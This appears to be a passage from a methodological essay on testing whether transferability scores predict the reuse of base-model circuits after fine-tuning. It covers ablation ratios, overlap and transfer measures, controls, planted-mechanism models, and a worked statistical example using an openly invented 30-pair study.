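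dependence = (accuracy without random components - accuracy without the circuit) / normal accuracy

Suppose a fine-tuned model is 90% accurate. Removing a random set of components lowers its accuracy to 80%, and removing the base circuit lowers it to 35%. The model's dependence on the base circuit is then (80 - 35)/90, or 0.50. If removing the circuit for an unrelated task lowers accuracy to 50%, the task-specific part of that dependence is only (50 - 35)/90, or 0.17. A study that reported only the 0.50 would greatly overstate how much of the task's own mechanism the model had kept.

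Listing a circuit's components cannot replace this test. Li and Subramani found that mostly the same components ranked highly across examples of true-or-false logic, but ablating them did little more damage than ablating random ones.

Researchers should then check that the circuit still does the same job. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures both how many connections the circuits for two tasks share and how well one circuit does the other's job. The second measure divides how well task B's circuit reproduces the model's behaviour on task A by how well task A's own circuit does. The same ratio would work for comparing circuits from before and after fine-tuning. If the base circuit, running alone, recovers 60% of the fine-tuned model's behaviour and the fine-tuned model's own circuit recovers 80%, the ratio is 0.75.

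We need to measure both overlap and transfer because overlap can be low whether or not two circuits do the same thing. When Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their word-copying study on subject-verb agreement, they again found circuits that differed in their connections but transferred almost perfectly, with an efficiency of 0.94 to 0.99. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits for variants of a single task had average overlaps between 0.30 and 0.66, and some pairs failed to transfer in either direction.

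A high ratio does not prove that each part of the circuit has kept its role. The stricter test is to patch head outputs between the two models on sentences with different answers, as in the "Anna" and "Mary" example.

### Which models and tasks to include

A score can also look good because of the models and tasks that researchers choose. Each of these additions prevents a different mistake:

| What to include | Mistake it prevents |
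|---|---|
| Circuits of unrelated tasks | Treating components that every task needs as a reused mechanism |
| Models with random weights that match only the pretrained statistics | Treating a benefit of weight scale as reuse |
| Several random seeds for each fine-tuning run | Treating chance differences between runs as differences between base models |
| Several recipes | Assuming that a result for one method or learning rate holds for others |
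| Cases in which the model stops using its old circuit | Praising a score that is right only because reuse is so common |
| A fixed ranking of the base models, for example by size | Crediting a score with information about the task when it only tracks the model |

A model with matched statistics lacks the pretrained model's circuit, so ablating the components where that circuit was located should do no more damage than ablating random components. If it does more, the outcome measure reflects something other than reuse, such as the importance of those positions in any network of the same design.

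Failures of reuse may be the hardest cases to collect, because successful fine-tuning often seems to strengthen mechanisms the model already has. Training that reverses a circuit's function can produce such failures. For example, Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 small to give the repeated name instead of the other name.

Researchers could also deliberately create failures of reuse by replacing the outputs of the base circuit's heads with averages throughout fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task without those heads. Backup heads might preserve much of the old method, so researchers would have to disable any known ones too.

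Finally, some comparisons should involve models of equal accuracy. If all the models get 95% of the test examples right and a score still separates those that reuse their circuits from those that don't, differences in accuracy can't explain the score's success. Exact matches are rare, so a study could compare models whose accuracies are within, say, half a percentage point of each other. It would also have to test them on the same examples, because two models can both reach 95% while getting different examples wrong.

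### Models with planted mechanisms

In an ordinary language model, nobody knows the true degree of reuse, so when a score and an ablation test disagree, either could be wrong. Small models with planted mechanisms help because researchers know the true degree of reuse in them.

Sun and Toneva made the 600 list-checking transformers described earlier by writing each algorithm in RASP, a programming language for describing what transformers can compute. They converted each program into a transformer, then generated 100 variants of each with different designs and weights. Sun and Toneva's similarity score averaged 0.43 among the four sorting algorithms, so it also reflects partial similarities between algorithms.

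A test of reuse would need models with a known history as well as a known algorithm. Starting from one planted mechanism, researchers could make three versions with the same accuracy:

- In version A, the old mechanism gets stronger.
- In version B, the old mechanism stays the same and a new one works beside it.
- In version C, the old mechanism is inactive and a new one does all the work.

A good measure of reuse should put A above C and give B a value in between. Ablation may get B wrong. If either mechanism in B can do the task alone, removing the old one has no effect, and B looks the same as C. Running the old mechanism alone would distinguish them, because it would succeed in B and fail in C. Such problems are worth finding before testing any predictor, because researchers can't tell whether a score predicts reuse if they have measured reuse incorrectly.

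A measure that works on planted models may still fail on a large model, because planted models are small and their mechanisms are much tidier than those that emerge from pretraining. If a measure fails even on planted models, it probably won't work on a large one.

### A worked example with 30 pairs

Here is an invented study. Researchers choose 30 pairs of a base model and a task, compute a transferability score for each, and fine-tune the models. They then measure accuracy and reuse, and find these correlations:

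| Quantities | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Score and accuracy | 0.80 |
| Accuracy and reuse | 0.50 |
| Score and reuse | 0.45 |

To get a 95% interval for the last correlation, we convert it to a scale on which its error is roughly normal, using z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 - r)). For r = 0.45, z is 0.485. The standard error is 1/√(30 - 3), or 0.192, so the interval for z is 0.485 ± 1.96 × 0.192. Converting the endpoints back to correlations gives 0.11 to 0.70. The relationship is probably positive, but it could be anywhere from very weak to fairly strong.

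Even this interval is too narrow if the 30 pairs come from, say, six models and five tasks. Each model would then appear in five pairs, and anything unusual about it would affect all five.

The score may predict reuse only because it predicts accuracy. In that case we would expect the correlation of 0.40 calculated earlier for these values, which is close to the observed 0.45. The partial correlation measures what is left. It is the correlation between score and reuse after we remove the part of each that a straight-line prediction from accuracy can explain:

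partial correlation = (c - ab) / √((1 - a²)(1 - b²))

Here *a*, *b* and *c* are the three correlations in the table, in order. The partial correlation shows where *c* falls between the limits described earlier. In the example, the partial correlation is (0.45 - 0.40)/√(0.36 × 0.75), or about 0.10.

Accuracy alone explains 25% of the variance in reuse. Accuracy and the score together explain 25.7%, so the score adds almost nothing. With 30 pairs, the 95% interval for the partial correlation between score and reuse, controlling for accuracy, runs from about -0.28 to 0.45, so we can't be sure of its sign. The researchers would need about 780 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true partial correlation of 0.10.

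The score could still be useful, because nobody knows the accuracy before fine-tuning, and a score that correlates with reuse at 0.45 is better than no forecast. But the researchers couldn't claim that it measures anything about mechanisms beyond what accuracy reflects.

A partial correlation also doesn't show what causes reuse. Suppose a well-developed base circuit leads to both a high score and more reuse, and reuse then makes the model more accurate. Accuracy is then partly a result of reuse, so adjusting for it removes some of the relationship between the score and reuse that we wanted to measure.

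Adjusting for accuracy can even create a relationship. Suppose the score and reuse are uncorrelated, but each has a correlation of 0.6 with accuracy. The partial correlation is then (0 - 0.36)/0.64, or -0.56. Among equally accurate models, those with low scores must owe their accuracy to something else, possibly reuse. The same can happen when researchers select models of equal accuracy, so they should also report the ordinary correlation. To learn about causes, they would have to intervene, for instance by damaging the base circuit before fine-tuning, and measure how the score and reuse change.

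### How noise limits the correlation

Measurements of reuse are noisy, and noise makes correlations smaller. The reliability of a measurement is the share of its variance that comes from real differences and not from noise. We can estimate it by measuring the same models twice and correlating the results. If the errors are random, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score × reliability of reuse)

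Suppose a score has no noise and predicts true reuse perfectly, but the reuse measure has a reliability of 0.5. The observed correlation would be √0.5, or about 0.71, so researchers who required a correlation of at least 0.8 would reject a perfect predictor.

In the invented study, a reliability of 0.5 would mean that the true correlation between score and reuse is about 0.45/0.71, or 0.64. The correlation between accuracy and reuse would also rise, from 0.50 to 0.71, so the partial correlation would increase only from 0.10 to 0.17. Noise therefore doesn't explain why the score adds so little to accuracy as a predictor of reuse.

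A reliability of 0.5 may not be unusually low. When Li and Subramani scored the same components on the same examples with EAP-IG and RelP, the two sets of scores had an average rank correlation of 0.36. If two measurements of reuse agreed only this well, the limit would be √0.36, or 0.6. The comparison is rough because they correlated the importance of components within a model, whereas testing a predictor requires the reliability of differences between models.

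Averaging repeated measurements increases reliability. If each of k measurements has reliability R, their average has reliability kR/(1 + (k - 1)R). Four measurements with R = 0.5 therefore give 0.8, which raises the limit from 0.71 to 0.89. Averaging reduces noise from the choice of examples or random ablation sets, but it doesn't help if a method consistently misses part of the circuit.

### Cost, choice of method and missing circuits

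Such a study would take 270 fine-tuning runs with 30 pairs, three recipes and three random seeds. That is a lot for large language models, but the original test of LogME on image classifiers took 4,410.

The measurements add less work than we might expect, because researchers need to find each base circuit only once, with some repeats, and can then ablate it in all nine fine-tuned versions. Testing the base circuit, one unrelated circuit and 20 random sets on 200 examples each takes 4,400 short prompts per model. The time needed to find circuits could still limit the study to fairly small models. When Chen, Zhu and Wang went from Mistral-7B to models with 13 and 30 billion parameters, the time needed to locate important components rose sharply.

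A more serious objection is that the result may depend on the circuit-finding method. If a score predicts reuse of EAP-IG circuits but not of RelP circuits, it may be predicting a quirk of EAP-IG. Researchers can decide in advance that a predictor has to work for both methods. They can also include tasks such as IOI, whose circuit people have studied by hand. But the two methods can share a weakness. For example, both could miss a backup head because the answer isn't sensitive to it until another head fails.

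Many of the tasks people care about have no known circuit. Methods for finding circuits work best when the answer is a single token and the prompt can be altered naturally to change the answer. Chen, Zhu and Wang limited every task to one-token answers for this reason. Li and colleagues extended the approach to translation by summing effects over all the words of the correct answer, but they had to mask every word of the English sentence to create the altered prompt. The components they found may therefore include many that only process English.

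If the base model can't do the task, it has no working mechanism for researchers to ablate, though it may have components that fine-tuning will use. Researchers could leave such tasks out or count them as zero reuse, and this choice could decide the result. Base models that fail at a task tend to get low transferability scores and may also be less accurate after fine-tuning, so counting them as zero would make almost any transferability score look better at predicting reuse.
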